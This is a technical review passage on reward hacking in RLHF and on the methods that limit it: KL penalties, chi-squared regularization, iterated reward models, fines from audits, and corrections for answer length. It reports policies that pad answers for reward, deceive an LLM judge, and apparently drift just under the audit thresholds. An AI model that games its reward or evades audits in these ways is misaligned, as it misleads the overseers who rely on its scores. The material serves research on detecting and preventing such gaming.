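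On three preference datasets, the method identified reliable scores better than the alternatives. For the half of the HelpSteer test answers with the narrowest ranges, the predictions explained 54% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 40% for the half with the highest ensemble confidence and 36% for a random half. The paper claims that the method reduces reward hacking, but it tests only prediction on a fixed set of answers, reports no results from reinforcement learning and leaves broader tests to future work. The width of the ranges also depends on held-out answers from the same source as the training data, so it may become unreliable once a policy writes answers far longer than any of them.

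## Limiting how far the policy moves and retraining the reward model

Reward models become less reliable as the policy's answers move away from the ones that people compared. A developer can keep the policy close to its starting point, where the scores are still fairly reliable, or retrain the reward model on new preferences between the answers the policy now writes. Retraining allows more improvement than staying close, but it needs new labels in every round.

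### What the KL penalty changes

The KL penalty grows faster the further the policy moves from the starting policy, so training settles where another step would add more to the penalty than to the proxy reward.

The invented gold curve from earlier peaks at d = 10.3, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, so quality falls beyond that point. Suppose the proxy reward rises by one point per unit of d. With a KL coefficient β, the policy then maximises d − βd², which is highest at d = 1/(2β).

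| KL coefficient | Final distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.81 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 3.09 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 625 | 25 | 0.86 |

With a coefficient of 0.05, the policy stops almost exactly at the gold peak. At 0.20, it misses about 40% of the possible improvement, and at 0.02 it moves far past the peak. A developer who sees only the proxy gain can't tell which coefficient is best.

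The penalty is particularly weak against length, because a policy can write more without writing anything unlikely. Suppose the reference model ends its answer after any given sentence with a probability of 20%, so its answers average five sentences. A policy that stops with a probability of only 5%, but otherwise writes in the same way, averages 20 sentences. Its KL divergence from the reference is

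$$\log\frac{0.05}{0.20} + 19\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.80} = 1.88 \text{ nats}$$

At the coefficient of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the penalty for making answers four times as long reduces the reward by less than 0.08 points. A reward model with even a slight preference for length would increase the reward by more than that.

### The penalty as early stopping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the KL penalty while training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner but did not measurably improve it at any given KL divergence. They describe the effect as "akin to early stopping".

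The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers therefore switched it off in their other experiments, though they warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings). PPO already limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its drift from the starting point. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and the researchers don't know why.

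Later experiments broadly support the conclusion that the penalty doesn't cure reward hacking. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against a judge with 14 billion parameters and saw similar reward hacking with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. Wang, Du and colleagues found that the penalty helped more. With a coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, but with 0.01 and 0.05 it fell by at most 0.007. They tried each coefficient with only one random seed. If the result holds, a penalty has a practical advantage over stopping early, because a developer who trains for too long loses little.

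Stopping early requires knowing when the policy's quality peaks. Estimating a win rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 400 human comparisons, because 1.96 × √(0.25/n) equals 0.05 when n is 384. Checking ten saved versions of a policy would take about 4,000 comparisons. The peak is often broad, so the checks needn't be frequent, but each one has to use raters who don't share the reward model's bias toward longer answers.

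A strong penalty can also prevent improvement. On tasks with checkable rewards, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that training made hacks rarer among the rewarded answers, but that raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 cancelled this benefit. Accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 82.1% because the penalty held the policy to the starting model's mixture of correct solutions and hacks. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", since it limits the damage without repairing the reward.

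*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the KL penalty with two alternatives. The first keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one, so the policy can move further over time. The second penalises large gradients instead, which favours policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly. Penalising gradients worked much better than either form of KL penalty when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, where there was less hacking to prevent, replacing the reference policy worked slightly better.

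### Rare answers with enormous scores

Even a very small KL divergence can leave room for a huge undeserved reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error and examines how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

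To construct such a policy, move a small share a of the probability to answers whose error is above t. If the reference policy writes such answers with probability q, the cost is

$$\mathrm{KL} = a\log\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-q}$$

Suppose a is 0.1% and t is one million.

| Chance of an error above t | Value of q | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| t⁻² (heavy-tailed) | 10⁻¹² | 0.02 nats |
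| e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed) | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1,000 nats |

Either change raises the expected reward by at least 1,000 points, since one answer in a thousand now scores at least a million more. With the heavy tail, more extreme answers add even more reward per nat. Shifting one answer in a million to errors above a billion also adds at least 1,000 points, but it moves the policy by only 0.00003 nats.

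The other answers hardly change. If true quality is light-tailed, its average hardly changes either, even though the policy earns an enormous reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. A policy would hardly ever sample an answer with a probability of 10⁻¹², so it would have to reach such answers through a series of smaller steps.

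With light-tailed errors, capping KL divergence limits the undeserved reward. In the exponential case, a cap of 10 nats lets the average error rise by at most about 12.6 points. But a weak penalty doesn't have the same effect as a cap. At a coefficient of 0.04, the penalty for the 1,000 nats in the table is only 40 points, while the reward gained is 1,000 points.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model followed a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward despite diverging from the Llama model by 13.35 nats.

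These tests suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is less likely for the two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. A developer can avoid the problem by using a bounded reward, such as the sigmoid of the difference between an answer's reward and that of a reference answer.

Overoptimization can also happen when the reward model's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the best policy's quality grow without limit. But the gold reward falls in many real experiments, and they think the most likely reason is that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a normal distribution and the reward model makes mistakes only on mediocre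 answers. Nearly all the answers with extremely high scores are mediocre ones with large errors, so their average quality is no better than a random answer's. Length inflation is even worse, because the padding that raises the score can also lower quality.

### A steeper penalty for unlikely answers

KL divergence counts the logarithm of how much more often the policy writes an answer than the reference does. The chi-squared divergence counts the ratio itself:

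$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

An answer that the policy writes 1,000 times as often as the reference counts as 6.9 (the natural log of 1,000) in the KL average and 1,000 in the chi-squared average. The heavy-tailed exploit that had a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about one million. With a tail of t⁻², the chi-squared divergence stays the same however extreme the answers are, so the policy can no longer get a large reward with a small divergence.

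Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show what such a penalty can guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's answers. Let G be the policy's gain in proxy reward and T its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations. Then

$$T \ge \frac{G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho}$$

The proof writes the standardised proxy reward as ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder uncorrelated with it. Moving the policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², so the second term can rise by at most √(1 − ρ²) · √χ². Subtracting this amount from G and dividing by ρ gives the bound.

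If ρ is 0.8, G is 2 and the chi-squared divergence is 9, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If the divergence is 16, the bound is −0.5, which does not guarantee any improvement. A developer needs some trusted labels to estimate ρ, but only for answers from the starting policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the penalty in RLHF, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The median true reward over five random seeds was 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the best KL penalty, against 16.37 for the starting policy and 9.16 for training without a penalty. Both penalties prevented a collapse, but the difference between them is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL results across seeds (0.27), so the evidence that chi-squared gives better answers is weak, though its results varied less. The researchers used the true reward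 to choose each coefficient, which a developer working on condolence messages couldn't do. They did not train a policy on the "true" reward, because it too could be hacked with enough optimization.

### Staying within the preference data

Both penalties measure distance from the starting policy, but the reward model is reliable near its training data, which may cover a different range of answers. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, penalise the policy only for leaving the range of the data. They train the reward model both to score answers and to predict the next token in the preference data. Training then assigns the lowest possible value to tokens that this prediction doesn't support and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged, so the policy can move any distance among them without penalty.

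In the experiments, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons when the answers contained only supported tokens, but on 58.10% when they contained unsupported ones. This is good evidence that the method identifies answers on which the reward model is unreliable.

The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter policy with proxies of three sizes. With their method, the gold reward kept rising throughout training, while most of the alternatives, which included a KL penalty and two conservative ensembles, led to overoptimization. The KL penalty failed even at divergences smaller than those their method reached without a decline in gold reward. Their method needs no new labels and little extra computation.

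It may do less against padding. Support is assessed one token at a time, so a condolence message can grow from 50 tokens to 1,000 using only ordinary words in an ordinary order. The experiments also relied on a gold model, which scores answers more consistently than people do.

### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

A developer can also limit the reward directly. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. They used two rewards, one for wording similar to a real reply and one for having the same intent as that reply, such as asking a question. As either reward rose, an average of other text-quality measures first improved and then got worse. They call this turning point the proxy point.

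Their method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while bringing each reward R_i to its proxy point θ_i:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \sum_i \mu_i\,(R_i - \theta_i)$$

Training adjusts the weights μ_i along with the policy. If a reward's target is 0.48 and its current average is 0.45, its weight rises. If the average reaches 0.50, the weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the reward back down.

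Two versions of the method did better than ordinary PPO, and the one that aimed for the exact targets stayed more stable than PPO when training ran three times as long. The targets had to be accurate, because setting them 10% too low made quality level off early and 10% too high caused overoptimization. When both rewards were used, the best targets differed from those for each reward alone, because the rewards were correlated.

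Finding the targets took either ten training runs or one run of twice the usual length with repeated quality checks. Both approaches require a trusted measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues tested the method only in this small setting, and Dai and colleagues had less success with a larger policy, whose proxy reward stayed near its target while its gold reward kept changing. A policy can presumably keep the same score while replacing good content with padding, so limiting the score doesn't guarantee that quality stays the same.

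### New labels for new answers

New preference comparisons can correct errors in the reward model that the policy now exploits. For example, if the policy has started to write 400-token condolence messages, raters can compare some of them, and the next reward model learns how people judge messages of that length.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each. If every round follows the same gold curve and the distances add up, the final gold reward is higher than after a single round by

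$$\beta\, d \log k$$

where β is now the coefficient in the gold formula that describes how quickly gains shrink. With the earlier values (α = 1 and β = 0.30), one round to d = 20 gives a gold gain of 2.03. Four rounds of d = 5 give 2.59 each, or 10.4 in total. This is probably far too optimistic, since the second round is unlikely to find as much to improve as the first.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF on a policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, a seven-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. With the first reward model, the gold reward turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. When the policy was restarted from its original version in each round, the gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergences.

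Training each reward model on all the preferences collected so far gave the best results. More data would have helped in any case, but how recent the data was also mattered, since reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also prevented the collapse with no more data than the first one had. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

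Restarting discards the improvements from earlier rounds, which limits how much the policy can improve, but continuing from the latest policy was worse. Policies that had overoptimized once were hard to repair, and on average their gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a blend of the latest policy and its starting point gave steady improvement, but it didn't fix the worst runs.

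Four rounds required labels for 4,000 instructions and four full training runs. The same model provided the labels and judged the results, so the labels corrected every bias the experiment could detect. Human raters who slightly prefer long answers would pass that preference on to each new reward model.

### Audits during training

Wang, Du and colleagues tried adding new judgements while the policy was still training. In some runs, a random share p of the policy's answers received an audit. In others, the audits targeted answers that the proxy scored above a second reward model by more than a set threshold. Answers without an audit earned the ordinary proxy reward. An audited answer with proxy score z_p and gold score z_g earned

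$$z_g - F\max(0,\; z_p - z_g - \tau)$$

where F sets the size of the fine and τ is the gap between the two scores that goes unpunished. Suppose a padded message has a proxy score of 3.0 and a gold score of 0.5, and τ is 1. The excess is 1.5 points. Auditing 20% of answers with F = 5 means a fine of 7.5 points, and auditing 2% with F = 50 means a fine of 75. The expected fine is 1.5 points in both cases.

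Gold scores were now part of the training, so separate judge models compared the final answers with the starting policy's. Each run covered about 307,000 answers.

| Training | Approximate number of audits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers, heavy fines | 6,000 | 67.2% |
| 20% of answers, light fines | 61,000 | 71.4% |
| Answers on which two reward models disagreed | 25,000 | 73.1% |
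| Lower score of two reward models, no audits | 0 | 61.4% |

At the same expected fine, auditing ten times as many answers raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare, heavy fines cut the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward did not match from 0.41 to 0.20, but they hardly improved the answers. The researchers attribute this partly to the size of the fines, which let a few fined answers dominate each update. Auditing 5% of answers without fines gave a win rate of only 68.0%, so the fines probably produced most of the benefit.

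Targeted audits gave the highest win rate, but per audit they were about as effective as random ones. The developers had set the threshold so that 5% of answers would qualify for an audit, but the share rose to 8.2% during training because the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed. This made auditing more expensive. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, which may be an early sign that the policy was learning to avoid audits, though the excess is statistically uncertain.

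The gold reward in these runs levelled off even without audits, so the experiment measures how much audits improve the final policy but doesn't show whether they postpone a decline. Audits would also be expensive if people did them. Even the 2% rate takes about 6,000 judgements, and the fine requires each one to be a numerical score on the reward model's scale rather than a choice between two messages.

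## Correcting the reward for length

Audits take a lot of work because someone has to judge quality. Tokens are easy to count, so many researchers correct the reward for length alone. Some subtract a length penalty from the score or rescale it, and others change the reward model so that its scores depend less on length. With every correction, researchers have to assume how much of the link between length and reward isn't explained by better quality.

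### A fixed price per token

The simplest correction is a linear penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{len}(y)$$

Subtracting a fixed penalty per token assumes that each extra token earns the same undeserved bonus in every answer to every prompt. In an invented example, the penalty λ is 0.4 points per 100 tokens. The same rate applies when one user asks for a condolence message and when another, whose father has just died, asks what they must do this week to arrange the funeral.

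| Prompt | Answer | Tokens | Score | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condolence | Short and kind | 100 | 2.0 | **1.6** |
| Condolence | Padded | 400 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Funeral | "Call a funeral director" and little else | 100 | 1.0 | **0.6** |
| Funeral | All the steps, in order | 600 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The penalty removes the incentive to pad the condolence message, but it also makes the unhelpful funeral answer score higher than the complete one. A smaller penalty can't fix this, because the padded message scores lower than the unpadded one only if λ is above 0.33 points per 100 tokens, and the complete funeral answer already scores lower than the unhelpful one above 0.30.

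A length penalty causes another difficulty in GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens have the same score, their rewards differ only by the penalty. Their advantages are then +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small the penalty coefficient λ is.

Results with linear penalties are mixed. Singhal and colleagues' penalty made training fail on two of three datasets. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tuned λ by hand and got better answers at a given length, both with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a value model. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that with GRPO, answers shortened rapidly and the task reward got worse at every λ the researchers tried.

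### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues' own method changes the reward model. They give it two outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, and fit the sum of the two to the preference data in the usual way. Two further terms in the loss separate them:

$$\left|\mathrm{corr}(r_Q, \mathrm{len})\right| - \mathrm{corr}(r_L, \mathrm{len}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left|W_Q \cdot W_L\right|$$

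The first term pushes r_Q's correlation with length towards zero and r_L's towards one. The second makes the weights of the two outputs, W_Q and W_L, point in unrelated directions. The researchers then discard r_L and train the policy on r_Q.

Suppose the padded condolence message gets 1.1 for quality and 1.9 for length, and the short one gets 1.6 and 0.4. The short message wins once the length output is removed. The complete funeral answer can also win if its content earns a high enough r_Q. But the method assumes that quality and length are uncorrelated overall, which is false if longer answers in the data tend to be better.

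A seven-billion-parameter reward model was trained on about 22,000 comparisons of assistant answers, with a loss that penalized correlation between reward and length. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on new pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. However, when people had preferred the shorter answer, the model was right only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3%. One possible reason is that the loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, while the accuracy test compares two answers to the same prompt.

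Chen and colleagues plotted GPT-4's judgements against answer length for many training settings. At 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained on r_Q beat the best ones trained on an ordinary reward, even though the ordinary runs also used reward clipping and length penalties and covered more settings. Eight students compared answers of similar length from the two groups and also preferred those from the r_Q policies. The students were told to value brevity and directness, but because the lengths were matched, this alone probably doesn't explain their preference.

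### The same scores at every length

A correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line relationship. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, impose a stricter condition. They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the reward model's loss whenever the scores in two bins have different distributions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Bradley–Terry}} + \lambda \sum_{m,\,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\left(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\right)$$

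Here P_m(r) is the distribution of scores in bin m. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

The method comes from causal inference. Ideally, changing only an answer's length would not change its score. Nobody can observe the same answer at a different length, so the researchers instead require that scores not depend on length across the dataset. This follows from the ideal but is weaker, because padding could still raise scores on some prompts and lower them on others. The requirement also removes any real advantage that long answers have on average. A second version compares the length bins separately within the preferred answers and within the rejected ones, so long answers can still score higher on average if people prefer them more often.

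Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on a planted bias by adding "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected one in the rest. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of test prompts. The share fell to 62.6% with the first version and 19.8% with the second. They show the length results only in plots, where both versions give a better trade-off between win rate and length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

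### A fitted curve

Zhao and colleagues, who found that reward rises with length up to about 100 tokens and then flattens, use their fitted curve to correct the reward model. If f(len) is the reward that the curve predicts from length alone, they continue training the reward model on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bradley–Terry}} + \left|\mathrm{corr}\big(r(x,y),\, f(\mathrm{len}(y))\big)\right|$$

Training alternates between the reward model and the curve every eight steps, so the curve tracks whatever length bias remains. The bias can have any shape, but the method still treats all reward that length predicts as bias.

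They compared this with a linear penalty and ODIN, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4 judged the answers against the starting model's, and the win rates are corrected for GPT-4's own preference for longer answers.

| Reward model | Best of 8: win rate, tokens | DPO: win rate, tokens | Accuracy when people preferred the longer / shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3%, 148 | 58.6%, 254 | 80.7% / 56.9% |
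| Linear penalty | 69.2%, 144 | 57.7%, 227 | 79.8% / 59.0% |
| ODIN | 71.4%, 115 | 58.9%, 244 | 78.6% / 59.5% |
| Fitted curve | 72.6%, 125 | 62.2%, 174 | 73.6% / 65.7% |

For direct preference optimization (DPO), Zhao and colleagues used the reward models to relabel a fixed set of answer pairs. The fitted curve shortened DPO answers by almost a third and gave the highest win rate with both methods. They left out PPO because it needs more computing power and careful tuning. In both tests, the reward model scored a limited set of existing answers, so a policy could not search for new weaknesses in the corrected reward.

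*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores afterwards. For each answer, the method fits a line to the scores of other answers of similar length, giving the closest lengths the most weight, and subtracts the score that the line predicts. If answers of about 1,600 characters average 2.0 points and answers of about 400 characters average 1.2, a long answer that scores 2.3 is corrected to 0.3 and a short one that scores 1.7 is corrected to 0.5. The method assumes that the bias changes slowly enough with length for a line to describe it well over a short range.

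### Rescaling within a group

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes Group Relative Reward Rescaling, which multiplies the reward by a factor instead of subtracting a penalty:

$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here ℓ_i is the length of answer i, and ℓ̄ is the mean answer length in its GRPO group. The method therefore needs no fixed target length, but it assumes that the policy's average length is a reasonable guide for each prompt. Because the reward is multiplied by a length factor, a very short answer with a reward near zero gains almost nothing from being short.

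The reward has to be positive, so for chat the researchers subtracted a reference answer's score from each answer's score and applied a sigmoid to the result. Suppose the reference answer scores 1.0 on both prompts in the earlier example, each group has only the two answers shown, and α is 0.33, the value the researchers chose.

| Answer | Reward before | Factor | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
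| Short condolence | 0.73 | 0.88 | **0.65** |
| Padded condolence | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Brief funeral answer | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Complete funeral answer | 0.82 | 0.64 | **0.52** |

This time the better answer wins on both prompts, but the result depends on the reference's score. If the condolence reference scored 2.0, the padded message would win again, by 0.48 to 0.44.

Rescaling doesn't fully solve the problem with tied scores either. When all the answers in a group have the same reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels that reward out, so the shortest answer gets the largest advantage even if every answer is bad. The researchers discard groups in which all answers earn the maximum reward, but not groups in which all are equally mediocre.

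They ran a short trial to set α and chose the largest value at which an answer with the group's best reward and average length would almost always keep a non-negative advantage. They then trained two Qwen3 models on prompts from real users.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard score, tokens | AlpacaEval score, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 66.6, 1,139 | 40.1, 737 |
| 4B, GRPO | 85.8, 2,374 | 33.9, 1,993 |
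| 4B, with rescaling | 85.9, 1,377 | 44.1, 859 |
| 8B, before training | 77.2, 1,171 | 50.2, 778 |
| 8B, GRPO | 90.6, 2,343 | 53.5, 1,670 |
| 8B, with rescaling | 92.8, 1,178 | 55.8, 765 |

These are the largest reductions in length among the chat experiments, and judged quality did not fall. Answers grew at first and then shortened, while under ordinary GRPO they grew throughout. The reward was already bounded and relative to a reference answer, so the doubling in length under ordinary GRPO also suggests that a reference answer alone does little to limit length. However, language models judged both benchmarks, and a policy in an earlier experiment did well on Arena-Hard by deceiving the judge.

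### When another bias takes over

Length is only one of the features that a reward model overrates. Lamparth and colleagues argue that when a developer suppresses one such feature, training may exploit another that is correlated with it. They call this reward bias substitution.

To test the idea, they trained a Llama model with three billion parameters using GRPO for 600 steps. The reward came from a strong open reward model, minus λ points per 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds and measured features that the penalty did not target.

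| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | unchanged | unchanged |

An AUROC of 0.72 means that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% of the time. Chance would give 0.50. The model's tendency to give in to a user's objections did not change by a statistically significant amount. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

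The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, since phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" use tokens. That fits the 0.04 rise in confidence, but it less clearly explains the 15-point loss in accuracy, which is large by comparison. The penalty was also severe, since at λ = 8 cutting 34 tokens adds 2.7 points to the reward. A weaker or better-shaped correction might do less harm.

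A simplified model shows how substitution can happen. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of length, confidence and quality, with weight a on length, and that the three features follow a joint normal distribution in the starting policy's answers. Under the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the mean of every feature then shifts by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the other two means by

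$$-\frac{a}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length, confidence}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{a}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length, quality})$$

If a/β is 1, and length has a covariance of −0.3 with confidence and +0.2 with quality, then confidence rises by 0.3 and quality falls by 0.2. The covariances are measured over the policy's own answers, so the same correction can help one policy and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. Developers therefore have to check the answers a policy produces under the corrected reward.

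The researchers also retested Huang and colleagues' correction on five reward models, using each to choose the best of several answers. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation became negative for the four most recent reward models, and for three of them it was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, the correlation stayed positive and grew for the same four models. The length-adjusted win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

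Of 30 published papers on correcting biases such as the reward for length, none reported enough to rule out that another bias had replaced the corrected one. Twelve showed that a policy's answers improved but did not track a stated set of other biases. For five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' own retests.

### Forecasting the effect of a correction

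The covariance in the simplified model is also useful with real reward models, because developers can measure it before training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy and score them with the old and the new reward model. If Δr is the change in an answer's score, they predict that the average amount of a feature f will change by

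$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\right]$$

where the covariance is among answers to the same prompt, and κ depends on how far training moves the policy.

For example, suppose four answers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens and contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 hedging phrases. A penalty of 0.4 points per 100 tokens changes their scores by −0.4, −0.8, −1.2 and −1.6. The covariance between hedging and the change in score is −0.3, so we expect the policy to hedge less, even though the penalty only counts tokens.

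To test the forecasts, the researchers started from six policies with 1.7 billion parameters that had already trained for 600 steps. They built eight edited reward models that rewarded headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than before, plus an unedited control. They finalized all the forecasts before training each policy for 200 steps against each of the nine reward models, 54 runs in total. Two of the edits made answers so long that many hit the length limit, and the researchers excluded those edits under a rule they had set in advance.

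For the other six edits, the covariance forecast gave the same direction for all six starting policies in 20 of 24 cases, and all 20 directions were right. It explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length. Another forecast, based on how much a score drops when the researchers delete a feature, explained 50% overall and only 7% of the change in length. The covariance forecast explained 84% of the change in length because it includes the extra reward that comes with the headers in long answers. When the researchers replaced the reward model with three better ones, the covariance forecast explained 66% of the change, using values of κ from the earlier runs.

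Predicting quality was harder. The same formula can use the gap between proxy and gold reward in place of a feature. Over steps 20 to 30, it ranked the six edits almost perfectly by their effect on this gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the ranking had roughly reversed, with a correlation of −0.77. A developer who judged these edits by a 30-step trial would also have chosen badly. For the three better reward models, the early order held until step 200.

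Wang, Zhang and colleagues also applied the formula to 13 earlier changes to the reward, including audits and length penalties. Its ranking of their effects on the gap had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured effects at step 100, but the researchers already knew those results. For the gold reward, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.51. The method can therefore show, with little compute, whether a length correction will also change hedging or formatting, but it can't yet show whether answers will be better at the end of a long run.

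The reversal seemed to occur because the policies changed most after edits that lowered the value of headers, which were already common in their answers. For the same reason, the early effects of a length penalty may be misleading when it is applied to a policy that already writes long answers. The researchers recommend recalculating the covariance during training.

### Whether quality declines later

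Few of these experiments can show when reward hacking begins. Chen and colleagues evaluated at most three saved versions of each policy, and Zhao and colleagues evaluated only finished policies. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tracks reward and length throughout training, but not an independent measure of quality.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, come closest. They studied DPO and two related methods. In DPO, the policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward. Subtracting α points per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and solving for the original reward gives

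$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y) + C(x)$$

When the preferred answer in a pair is longer, the length term accounts for part of the preference, so training changes the policy's probabilities less.

The researchers trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise online posts, with and without such a correction, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with human-written ones. The correction changed the win rate at a given KL divergence and improved it after adjusting for length. But the win rate still rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. For part of the range, the corrected policy did worse than the ordinary one, and the researchers think the correction may have made overoptimization worse.

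Rafailov and colleagues also measured how closely the implicit reward followed length. It followed length more closely in smaller models and, for models of every size, when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features first. If so, tightening the KL budget could make the implicit reward follow length more closely.

This is the best evidence that length corrections treat a symptom of reward hacking. It comes from one correction and one summarisation task, so other methods might still delay hacking. The confidence experiment also suggests that length is a symptom, since a policy can write shorter answers and still get worse. Longer answers don't always indicate hacking, either. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues switched to better reward models, both answer length and gold reward rose.

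Correcting the reward for length is still useful, even though it treats a symptom. A condolence message with half the padding is better for the person who receives it, and the students' comparisons suggest that correcting the reward model can improve answers even at the same length. To find out whether a correction also delays the decline in quality, researchers would have to train on the same reward with and without the correction, and measure quality at many points in both runs with a judge that doesn't favour length.
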